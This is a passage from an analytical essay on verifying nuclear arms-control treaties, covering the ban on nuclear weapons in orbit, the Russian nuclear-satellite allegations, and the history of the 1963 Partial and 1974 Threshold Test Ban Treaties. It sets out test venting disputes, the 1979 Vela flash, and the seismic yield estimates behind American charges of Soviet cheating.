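Huber counts 16,946 payloads among the 44,964 catalogued objects now in orbit. The owners of large radars and telescopes can follow most of them. In May 2026 three research organisations brought experts to Geneva to discuss how to check compliance with Article IV. *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's report on the meeting, notes that tracking can identify an object but cannot verify its payload.

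Space therefore does well on two of the four tests for a line and badly on a third. It has a short name, and it is nearly always clear whether an object is in orbit. But outsiders may not be able to detect a breach, because they can watch a satellite enter orbit without knowing whether it carries a forbidden weapon.

Radiation offers one way to check whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) describes a method for inspecting a satellite in the orbit of Kosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022. That orbit is about 2,000 kilometres up, in a belt of fast protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. If a satellite there carried a thermonuclear weapon, the protons would knock neutrons out of the weapon's uranium casing. An inspecting satellite 4 kilometres away could pick up these neutrons with a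 detector 30 centimetres square.

Danagoulian estimates that roughly 1,200 of these neutrons would reach the detector in 7.2 days and that it would register about five. Even this small signal would give a 99 per cent chance of recording at least one neutron, with almost no false counts expected. Danagoulian chose the distance partly because American, Chinese and Russian satellites have passed each other at 4 to 10 kilometres without causing a serious political crisis. However, the detector exists only in simulation, and the method depends on the natural radiation in that belt.

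Huber considers the harder case of a warhead hidden among thousands of similar satellites, using SpaceX's Starlink network as the example. Inspecting satellites would fire a beam of high-energy photons at each Starlink satellite, causing any uranium or plutonium in a warhead to fission and emit neutrons. Checking all 7,852 satellites within five years, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead, would take 69 inspecting satellites of one design.

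Inspecting a random tenth of the network would take only 17, but detection would be much less likely. A warhead would have a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample and, if it was, a 90 per cent chance of being detected, so a state that hid one warhead would run a 9 per cent risk of discovery. A state that hid five would run a risk of about 37 per cent. The beam would add less than 1 per cent to the radiation that each satellite receives over five years, but the satellite's owner would still have to let a foreign spacecraft come close and fire the beam at it. Huber assumes that governments have negotiated an agreement to allow this.

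Inspecting payloads before launch, which GCSP also lists as an option, would be simpler because the payload is then in a known building that inspectors can reach. But military satellites still contain secrets, so this would bring back the problem of the 1960s. Participants in Geneva thought reopening the treaty was politically unrealistic, and few considered a formal verification protocol feasible at present.

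### The Russian nuclear satellite

The dispute over Russia became public in February 2024, when American officials said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. Unnamed officials described the weapon as nuclear-capable. American officials have also expressed concern that the Russian satellite Kosmos 2553 is a test platform for such a weapon and might carry some of its components. Russia says the satellite is for surveillance and remote sensing.

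Such a weapon would be useful against networks with too many satellites to shoot down one by one. Huber cites an estimate that a single nuclear explosion could immediately affect about a fifth of the low-orbit band, and that electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field could go on damaging satellites for months or years. William Alberque, a former head of NATO's nuclear non-proliferation centre, told Cook (2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*) that the weapon would probably also disable Russian and Chinese satellites.

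In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons designed to go there. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia complained that the text covered only weapons of mass destruction. The following month it proposed a resolution against weapons of any kind in space, which failed with seven votes for and seven against.

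The veto is weak evidence that Russia was planning a breach, because a government that intended to comply might still refuse to endorse a resolution prompted by its rival's accusations. The two 2024 drafts also continued the disagreement from the seabed talks, in which Moscow had wanted a broader ban than Washington did, and each side again preferred the scope that suited its own forces.

The allegation has become more specific in 2026. In June, Major General Michael Traut, the head of Germany's Space Command, spoke of a suspicion that Russia might be working on technology to put a nuclear device in orbit. On 20 November, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) described a new US Defense Intelligence Agency report that Russia was developing a satellite to carry such a device. Three days later, German media reported that Western intelligence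 services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. The satellite had reportedly been complete and kept near Moscow for several years, could be launched within 60 days and would be operational soon afterwards.

It is harder to establish how confident the intelligence services are. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, notes that the German stories variously say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. The stories do not preserve the original warnings' wording or level of confidence. NATO members share intelligence, so the American and German assessments may rest partly on the same evidence.

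Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they were hardly worth taking seriously. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit (*What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, 2026).

Even if every detail in the German reports is correct, a satellite in storage near Moscow does not break Article IV, which forbids placing such a weapon in orbit but not building one. Russia would break the article only by launching the satellite. Other governments would see the rocket go up, but they would still rely mainly on intelligence gathered on the ground to judge whether it carried a warhead. Most of the treaty's parties have no such intelligence of their own, so they would have to decide whether to trust Washington or Moscow.

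### Interceptors and other legal weapons

The United States is meanwhile planning weapons in orbit that Article IV allows. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors that orbit the Earth and strike enemy missiles in flight. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI's yearbook, reports that Trump put the cost at $175 billion, while independent estimates range from $161 billion to $542 billion. The administration wants a working system before Trump's term ends in January 2029, but many experts doubt that space-based interceptors would be reliable.

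An interceptor without a nuclear warhead is a conventional weapon, so the Outer Space Treaty does not restrict it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned space-based missile defences, but the United States left that treaty in 2002. China and Russia condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025, saying that it would turn space into "an arena for armed confrontation". Huber and the participants in Geneva suggest that space-based defences could give a state a reason to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty bans.

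Raju expected the interceptors to be the first weapons that any state had openly deployed in orbit. But on 14 September 2026 the United States confirmed for the first time that it already had weapons in space, citing threats from Russia and China, as Randolph (2026) reports in *It's official*. Troy Meink, the air force secretary, would not say whether they were designed to physically destroy their targets or to interfere with them by other means such as jamming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force reveals it has weapons in orbit at Pentagon conference*. The announcement therefore does not establish that any missile interceptors are in orbit.

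A ban on every weapon in space, as Russia proposed in 2024, would have to define "weapon". Raju gives the example of a spacecraft that removes debris with a robotic arm and could use the same arm to damage another country's satellite. An inspector could examine the spacecraft thoroughly and still not know what its owner meant to do with it.

A missile launched from Earth to destroy a satellite is easier to see. The United States, China, India and Russia have all destroyed their own satellites this way, most recently Russia in November 2021. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, argues that a ban on such tests would be feasible to verify because the tests, like nuclear explosions, can be observed. Several governments have pledged not to conduct them, and VCDNP says these pledges have helped prevent any more since 2021.

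## Why did the 1963 test ban leave out underground explosions?

A nuclear explosion is usually far easier to detect from abroad than a warhead inside a satellite, but how easy depends on where the explosion happens. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had hoped to ban every test, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty) bans explosions only in the air, in space and under water. It allows them underground if no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders.

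Fear of fallout led to the test ban talks. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with a yield of about 15 megatons, almost double what its designers expected. FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* recounts that the crew of a Japanese fishing boat developed radiation sickness. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that a ban needed no inspectors because other countries would record any nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that only the largest explosions were certain to be noticed.

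### Signals in air, water, space and rock

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. Herbert Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for the CIA, describes what they agreed about each environment:

- In the atmosphere, an explosion produces a flash, a pressure wave, a burst of radio waves and radioactive debris. Listening posts could locate a one-kiloton explosion by its pressure wave up to an altitude of at least 30 kilometres. Aircraft could then collect debris two to five days later to confirm the time and place.
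- Under water, sound travels so well that instruments in the ocean can pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away.
- In space, satellites could detect gamma rays and neutrons from an explosion hundreds of thousands of kilometres from the Earth. In 1958 this was only theory. The United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites, which it had built for the purpose, a week after the treaty entered into force.
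- Underground, the rock hides the flash and traps most of the debris. What reaches other countries is mainly seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

Lightning can produce the same kind of radio signal as an explosion in the air, and a meteor can produce the same kind of pressure wave, but neither produces fission products. Analysts of an underground test often have only the seismic record.

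That record contains clues to whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Many earthquakes also start tens of kilometres down, deeper than anyone can drill a hole for a bomb. But Shea's *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff*, a CIA account from about 1969, explains that some of these methods fail when the signal is weak.

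The experts in Geneva designed a network of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. They expected it to identify at least 90 per cent of disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The rest might still lead to as many as 100 requests for inspection a year. The network could distinguish only a small percentage of one-kiloton underground explosions from earthquakes. Even an inspection team at the right spot would have to look for recent tunnels or abandoned equipment, and might need to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

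### Three inspections or seven

Formal negotiations on a full ban began in October 1958, and the three powers stopped testing while they talked. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the American delegation soon reported that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. It also presented calculations that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might make its seismic signal a hundred times weaker. The Soviet delegation dismissed both claims as an attempt to prevent agreement, while opponents in Washington took them as proof that nobody could verify a ban.

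In 1960 the United States then proposed a ban on underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, and on tests in the air, under water and in space as far out as anyone could detect them. The Soviet Union accepted much of this approach, provided that smaller underground tests also stopped for a time while scientists improved their detection methods. The two sides planned to settle the length of that pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later.

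The number of inspections came to stand for the whole dispute. In 1961 the United States asked for 12 to 20 a year on Soviet territory, and by the spring of 1963 President Kennedy had come down to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Khrushchev told Western visitors that agreeing to three had used up his credibility with his colleagues.

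Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying AI agreements, that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Shea's figures support this. At the end of the 1960s, after years of better instruments, American analysts still could not identify 20 to 30 Soviet tremors a month, or 240 to 360 a year, that were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock. Three inspections would have covered about 1 per cent of them, and seven would have covered 2 or 3 per cent. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so a cheat's chance of being caught was higher than these percentages, but four more inspections would still have left most of the tremors unexamined.

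Agreeing on five inspections would not have been enough either, because the two sides also disagreed about the size of the area to search, who would be on the inspection teams, and how many automatic seismic stations to install. William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, told Soviet diplomats in January 1963 that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block an inspection, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

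In Schelling's terms, no number of inspections between three and seven stood out as a place to stop. Zero did, but the United States would forgo inspections only in environments where it did not need them. The United States and Britain had offered a ban on those terms in August 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected it at the time because it let testing continue underground.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections, saying the West would use them for spying, and called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both sides believed they could monitor these environments with their existing systems. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and in ten days produced a treaty that has no inspectors, control posts or supervisory commission.

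The United States had also wanted an exception for peaceful explosions in the atmosphere, but the negotiators dropped it. The treaty covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests, because without further controls nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. The Antarctic Treaty had dealt with this problem in the same way.

The treaty left out underground tests partly because they were hard to detect and partly because both governments wanted to go on testing. The American military strongly preferred a limited ban to a full one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in the Senate only after the administration promised a comprehensive programme of underground tests. Moscow told its Chinese critics that the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from testing underground or enlarging its stockpile, in a statement that a senator read out in the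 debate printed as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Better seismographs would have removed one objection to a full ban in 1963, but it may not have been the decisive one.

### A border for radioactive debris

Under Article I of the *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), an underground explosion is illegal if it causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible. A test in the air is illegal because of where the explosion takes place, but the legality of an underground test depends on whether its debris crosses a border, which is affected by geology, wind and the distance to the nearest border. A large leak in the middle of a large country may therefore be legal when a smaller one near a frontier is not.

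Two American officials drafted the clause in 1962. One of them, James Goodby, had worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, and knew that underground explosions were hard to contain completely. But the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a collection of declassified documents, reports that American and Soviet negotiators never seriously discussed the wording. They left open how much debris has to cross a border to violate the treaty and whether gas counts as debris.

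Within months of the treaty, American officials were arguing about how much radioactive debris could cross a border before it counted as a violation. In March 1964 a small test in Nevada, code-named Pike, leaked, and the White House could not rule out that measurable debris had reached Mexico. The Atomic Energy Commission also hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives, which would throw some radioactive material into the air. U. Alexis Johnson set out the two positions in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*. The commission wanted to treat debris as "not present" when the amount was small compared with the limits in accepted health guides. It cited the American reactor at McMurdo station, which released slight radioactivity despite the Antarctic Treaty's ban on disposing of radioactive waste. The arms control agency answered that nothing in the test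 ban's text allowed small amounts.

The commission's reading was more practical, since some trace of almost any leak will eventually cross a border. But it would have replaced a yes-or-no test with a numerical limit, which the two governments had never negotiated. Under the strict reading, however, a leak that would once have gone unnoticed can count as a violation as detectors improve.

Washington counted both radioactive particles and gases as debris under the treaty, while Moscow counted only particles. The treaty's English and Russian texts are equally authentic, and Adushkin and Leith (2001), in *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions*, note that the Russian text uses a word for fallout. Fallout is material that settles on the ground, and xenon and krypton, the main gases that seep out of a test, do not settle. The Soviet reading therefore had some basis in the text,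 though it was also convenient for Moscow.

Adushkin and Leith report that half of the underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, were fully contained. Most of the others leaked small amounts of short-lived radioactive gas, some of which may have crossed a border. Under the Soviet reading of the treaty, that would not have been a violation.

### A crater in Kazakhstan

The first open quarrel over the clause followed a Soviet test on 15 January 1965. Engineers set off a bomb 178 metres under a riverbed at Semipalatinsk to make a reservoir. The explosion left a crater 415 metres wide and 100 metres deep.

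American seismographs recorded the explosion, and American monitors later collected debris from it in the Far East. On 19 January, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that it had detected some "venting", or escape of radioactive material, in amounts too small to cause measurable exposure. The same day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and suggested that the Soviets might have misjudged the yield or depth.

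The Soviets also complained about an American experiment that had deliberately run a reactor until it burned up. On 22 January Dobrynin remarked that both events may have been accidents, according to source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Three days later he told Rusk, in effect, that no debris could have left Soviet territory.

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether this was a breach. CIA and State Department officials thought it was, but Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, did not. The CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1965) records that Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called it a deliberate violation.

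Later evidence supports the officials who thought the test was a breach. The Soviet engineers had placed the charge to throw earth out of the ground, so the release was no accident, although they may not have expected debris to travel so far. In Russian figures reproduced by Adushkin and Leith, this is the only Semipalatinsk test that left identifiable fallout beyond the Soviet border. If those figures are right, the test broke the treaty even under Moscow's narrower reading.

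The figures for Semipalatinsk leave out the Soviet Union's Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, which had a worse record. A test there on 27 October 1966 released about 10 million curies of radioactivity, and American officials also protested that test.

### Baneberry and the agreement to keep quiet

The worst American leak came on 18 December 1970, when a Nevada test code-named Baneberry opened a fissure about 96 metres long and released a radioactive cloud that rose 8,000 feet. Hundreds of workers had to leave, and 86 of them had been exposed to radiation. Canadian authorities detected radioactive particles on their side of the border. Because these were particles, the release was hard to defend on either government's reading of the treaty.

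Canada raised the matter in Washington but made no formal protest. When Dobrynin first brought it up, an American official handed him a note about leaks from Soviet tests in the same month. The United States stopped testing for six months and put much more effort into containment.

By then the two governments usually complained to each other in private. In 1967 the Soviet Union had asked the United States to stop raising such incidents, because others could exploit them to undermine the treaty. In December 1971 an American diplomat, Holsey Handyside, told a British colleague that both superpowers benefited from "the existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". Nobody has found a written agreement, and the National Security Archive treats the understanding as tacit.

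The United States kept protesting because it wanted a record to show Congress and hoped the Soviets would take more care. In a January 1975 note, included in the State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State*, it complained about two tests from the previous year and referred to 17 earlier ones that had also sent debris abroad. That made 19 Soviet tests in little more than a decade, and Handyside said the United States did not raise every case. The Soviets usually denied that anything had crossed the border. The American government did not publicly acknowledge the protests until 1986.

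Keeping quiet about the leaks probably helped the treaty survive. A public finding of 19 Soviet violations would have strengthened the treaty's opponents in the Senate, and Moscow could have responded by pointing to the leak from the American Baneberry test. But the silence also left the other parties unable to judge how well the superpowers were complying, and the two governments never settled what the clause meant. They tolerated leaks that each could present as accidents, whereas a deliberate test in the atmosphere would have been much harder to explain away.

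### How often American tests leaked

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that the United States carried out 723 underground tests between 1961 and 1992, and that 105 of them, or 14.5 per cent, had "containment failures". Another 287 had operational releases, which are usually small and occur when crews take samples or seal a drill hole. Nine had other kinds of release, and 322 were contained. Of the 427 tests in which nobody expected a release, about a quarter had containment failures.

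The 105 failures include tests from the two years before the treaty existed and any release into the air, whether or not it reached a border, so not all of them breached the treaty. The releases also varied enormously in size. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989) attributes 14.8 million of the 25.3 million curies released before 1971 to three tests in 1962, and another 6.7 million to Baneberry. From 1971 to 1988, American underground tests released about 54,000 curies in all, whereas a single one-kiloton explosion above ground would release about 10 million.

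The American record after Baneberry shows that care could prevent nearly all large leaks. Soviet tests kept leaking through the 1970s and, at Novaya Zemlya, into the 1980s.

### What the treaty changed

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests before the treaty. Neither they nor Britain is known to have carried out one since, so the treaty's main ban has worked for more than sixty years.

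The treaty did not slow testing. Adushkin and Leith count 742 Soviet tests. Of these, 522 were underground, and all but one or two of those took place after the treaty. The Soviet Union averaged about 16 tests a year from 1949 to 1962, nearly all above ground, and about 19 a year from 1964 to 1990. The move underground also deprived American intelligence of some of its best evidence. Shea complained that without debris to analyse, the United States knew much less about Soviet progress in weapon design.

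Much of the public pressure for a full ban ended once the fallout stopped. Serious negotiations on a full ban did not resume for 14 years, although the superpowers agreed in 1974 to the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests.

France and China never signed the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. When American diplomats complained in 1976 about fallout from a Chinese test, a Chinese official replied that the United States had "no credentials" to raise the question because it had done the same.

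France and China nevertheless moved their tests underground. France faced protests from Pacific governments and an adverse ruling from the International Court of Justice. In 1975 President Ford approved technical help to encourage the French to keep their tests underground. A Chinese official said in 1980 that his country needed atmospheric tests until it could test underground, and that American help would speed the change. Because they could test underground, both countries could give up atmospheric tests and still develop new weapons.

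The French tests also showed a weakness in the treaty's wording. The treaty forbids parties from "in any way participating in" a banned explosion anywhere. In the early 1970s the Pentagon wanted to use French tests to study the effects of nuclear weapons, and in 1973 it planned to use helicopters to send radar signals through a mushroom cloud. The State Department had warned the year before that such close observation could count as taking part, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled it.

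### A flash over the ocean

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because its shock wave hides the fireball for a fraction of a second.

The other evidence was less clear. The satellite's two light sensors recorded different levels of brightness, and American aircraft searched for debris but found none. A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, but several analysts in American defence and intelligence agencies thought it probably did. The treaty's parties had banned tests in the atmosphere partly because explosions there leave several kinds of evidence, but in this case the experts had one strong signal and little to confirm it.

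Even if an explosion had been confirmed, it would still have been unclear who was responsible. In 1965 seismographs located the explosion inside the Soviet Union, so the only dispute was how far the debris had travelled. A location in the open ocean does not identify a government, and none has claimed responsibility for the flash. Suspicion has fallen mainly on Israel, South Africa or the two together. The National Security Archive links the question to a 1964 American intelligence report that a country seeking nuclear weapons would need to carry out at least one test. Israel and South Africa had both joined the treaty by the time of the flash, so if either was responsible, it broke the ban. No international body has ruled on whether either did.

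## What happened when the limit on testing was a number?

The 1963 treaty set no limit on the size of underground tests. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which bars their countries from underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Both leaders were in a hurry. They had hoped to sign a larger agreement on strategic weapons at their Moscow summit, and van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the leaders wanted something else to show for the meeting. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the delegation flew to Moscow for "a few days" of technical discussions and stayed for five weeks. By then the two sides had completed the treaty except for the numerical limit on testing.

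### How the number came to be 150

Soviet weapons officials first wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two tests above a megaton, three or four at 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. Soviet diplomats thought this would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that a treaty allowing megaton tests would be hard to defend abroad. The delegations settled on a single threshold and printed the text on treaty paper with a blank space for the figure.

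Accounts differ on how the leaders filled the blank. Bill Hyland, a former deputy to Henry Kissinger, gave his version at an embassy reception in 1984. He said the American military wanted 600 kilotons, but Kissinger thought that was far too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. At the summit, according to Hyland, Nixon asked for 150 instead. The Soviet leaders discussed it in another room, then returned and accepted. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until the premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen.

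Van der Vink and Paine give the opposite account. They write that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the offer after the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150.

The accounts differ on whether the Americans talked the number down or up, and neither explains why 150 was the natural limit. Van der Vink and Paine say that foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three American figures, and that 150 was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work. A cap also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large tests in Nevada were already shaking buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union still had a remote Arctic test site.

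The limit took effect only in 1976, and both sides used the time before then to test larger weapons. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told Congress that the last large American tests had supplied enough data for the warheads of two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II.

### An allowance for mistakes

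Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for 145 kilotons may come out at 155. The two governments therefore recorded an understanding, later called the "whoops" clause, that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though they would be a reason for concern and consultation.

The understanding did not define how large a slight breach could be. It also depended on whether the breach was intended, which seismographs do not measure. A government that tested at 165 kilotons could always say it had aimed for 150.

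The negotiators were more successful with another question of intention, which they settled with a boundary on the map. The Soviet Union wanted to keep using nuclear explosions to dig canals and hollow out gas stores, and any such explosion could double as a weapons test. A companion treaty, signed in 1976, set the same 150-kiloton limit for a single peaceful explosion. To decide which treaty applied, each country declared its weapons test sites. Any explosion inside them counts as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counts as peaceful. This meant that nobody had to prove what an explosion was intended for, though Soviet engineers might still have learned something about weapons from digging a canal.

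### From a tremor to a yield

A distant seismograph measures how much the ground moves. Analysts have to work out from this how much energy the explosion released. They usually start with P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound does and arrive first. From the height of these waves at many stations they calculate a magnitude, and then they use a formula:

m = a + b log Y

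Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. Analysts estimate a and b by fitting the formula to past explosions of known yield. To calculate a yield from a magnitude, they rearrange the formula: log Y = (m − a) / b.

The constants differ between test sites. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P wave. The rock beneath the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and lets the wave through. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada.

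Suppose stations around the world record a magnitude of 6.08. With the constants for Semipalatinsk, log Y = (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.17, so the yield is about 149 kilotons, which is within the limit. With the constants for Nevada, the same magnitude gives log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 464 kilotons, which is about three times the limit.

The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) prints slightly different constants: 4.45 and 0.77 for eastern Kazakhstan, 3.87 and 0.86 for Nevada. They change the answer noticeably:

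| Source of the constants | Yield at magnitude 6.08, eastern Kazakhstan | Yield at magnitude 6.08, Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Khalturin and colleagues | 149 kilotons | 464 kilotons |
| National Research Council | 131 kilotons | 371 kilotons |

Even with the right test site, then, two respectable sets of constants put the same explosion 18 kilotons apart.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield. With b = 0.75, an unnoticed offset of 0.35 magnitude units inflates the estimate by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.35/0.75, or about 2.9. The United States had seen this with one of its own tests in 1965, when it set off 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300.

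American analysts in the 1970s had no constants for Kazakhstan, so they used the Nevada formula and subtracted a "bias correction" for the difference in rock. The treaty's protocol required each side to share data on the geology of its test areas and the yields of two past explosions in each, which would have helped. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which some senators opposed because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The two governments promised to observe the limit anyway, and did so for more than a decade without the data they had agreed were necessary to check it.

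### The case for a Soviet violation

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. President Carter's administration complained in private, and Moscow rejected the complaints. By early 1985 the United States had sent 13 inquiries about Soviet tests, and the Soviet Union had sent 8 about American tests.

In 1977 the centre's scientific panel accepted that it needed a bias correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test's yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2 magnitude units and their own estimate for Semipalatinsk as 0.45. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Under the paper's version of the Nevada formula,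 that magnitude corresponds to about 630 kilotons with no correction, 355 with the official correction and 173 with the paper's own.

The Reagan administration made the accusation public, telling Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a review by a congressional advisory body, describes two arguments behind the charge. Several tests in eastern Kazakhstan had produced much larger seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The largest Soviet explosions there had also grown markedly about two years after the treaty, which suggested that the Soviet Union had at first kept to the limit and then begun to exceed it.

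Defence officials added that a secret test at 300 or 450 kilotons would be useful to Soviet designers, because most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, objected that the evidence came from interpreting signals received thousands of miles away. That was true, and it was as much a problem for those alleging cheating as for those who wanted the treaty.

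### The seismologists answer

The argument from magnitudes largely depends on the bias correction. Evernden and Marsh checked their correction against a second kind of wave, which travels along the Earth's surface and mostly avoids the hot rock beneath Nevada. The two kinds of wave gave matching yields for Soviet tests only when Evernden and Marsh subtracted about 0.45 magnitude units at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at the Arctic site. The timing of P waves, a separate measurement, also supported 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. British government seismologists had been getting lower yields than the Americans for years, and Ifft writes that both countries eventually accepted the British figures as more accurate.

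The growth in Soviet tests also had innocent explanations. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that a similar rise occurred in Kazakhstan in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. It adds that a government that had been cheating would hardly have invited American scientists to calibrate its test site, since better constants would also expose its past tests.

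The two sides argued just as hard about the margin of error. Officials described their method as accurate to "a factor of two", which means that 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300. The Defense Department told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. That is possible but very unlikely, because the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower. Two such tests would both pass about once in 1,600 attempts, and three about once in 64,000. A country that cheated with a 300-kiloton test would be just as likely to get a reading of 600 or higher.

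This reasoning works for random errors, which differ from one test to the next. An error in the bias correction shifts every reading the same way, so a cheat who knew that the other side's correction was too large could exploit it on every test. The American correction was too small, which made Soviet tests look bigger than they were.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had best estimates above the limit under some methods of calculation. When analysts treated American tests the same way, about as many were above it. One would expect this if both countries tested up to the limit, because yield estimates have some random error and about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will be estimated too high.

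The Reagan administration called the review flawed, but when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for technical evidence of this, it gave none. Van der Vink had directed the review, so his later article with Paine does not independently confirm it. Paine also worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near Soviet test sites. But Livermore, a weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to excuse Moscow, had reached the same conclusion from its own statistics.

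Some Soviet tests may still have exceeded the limit. Even with their larger correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for several of the biggest tests. They thought a slightly larger correction or some oddity of the rock might explain the excess, but conceded that the tests might have been somewhat over 150 kilotons. The seismologists' evidence was strong against the charge that tests had reached two or three times the limit, but much weaker against a charge of 170 kilotons. Ifft, writing long after the Soviet collapse, says he still does not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, and that it is not clear how often the United States did so by accident.

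### Measuring at the test site

President Reagan wanted a way to measure a test's yield without relying on distant seismographs, and his administration chose a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield.

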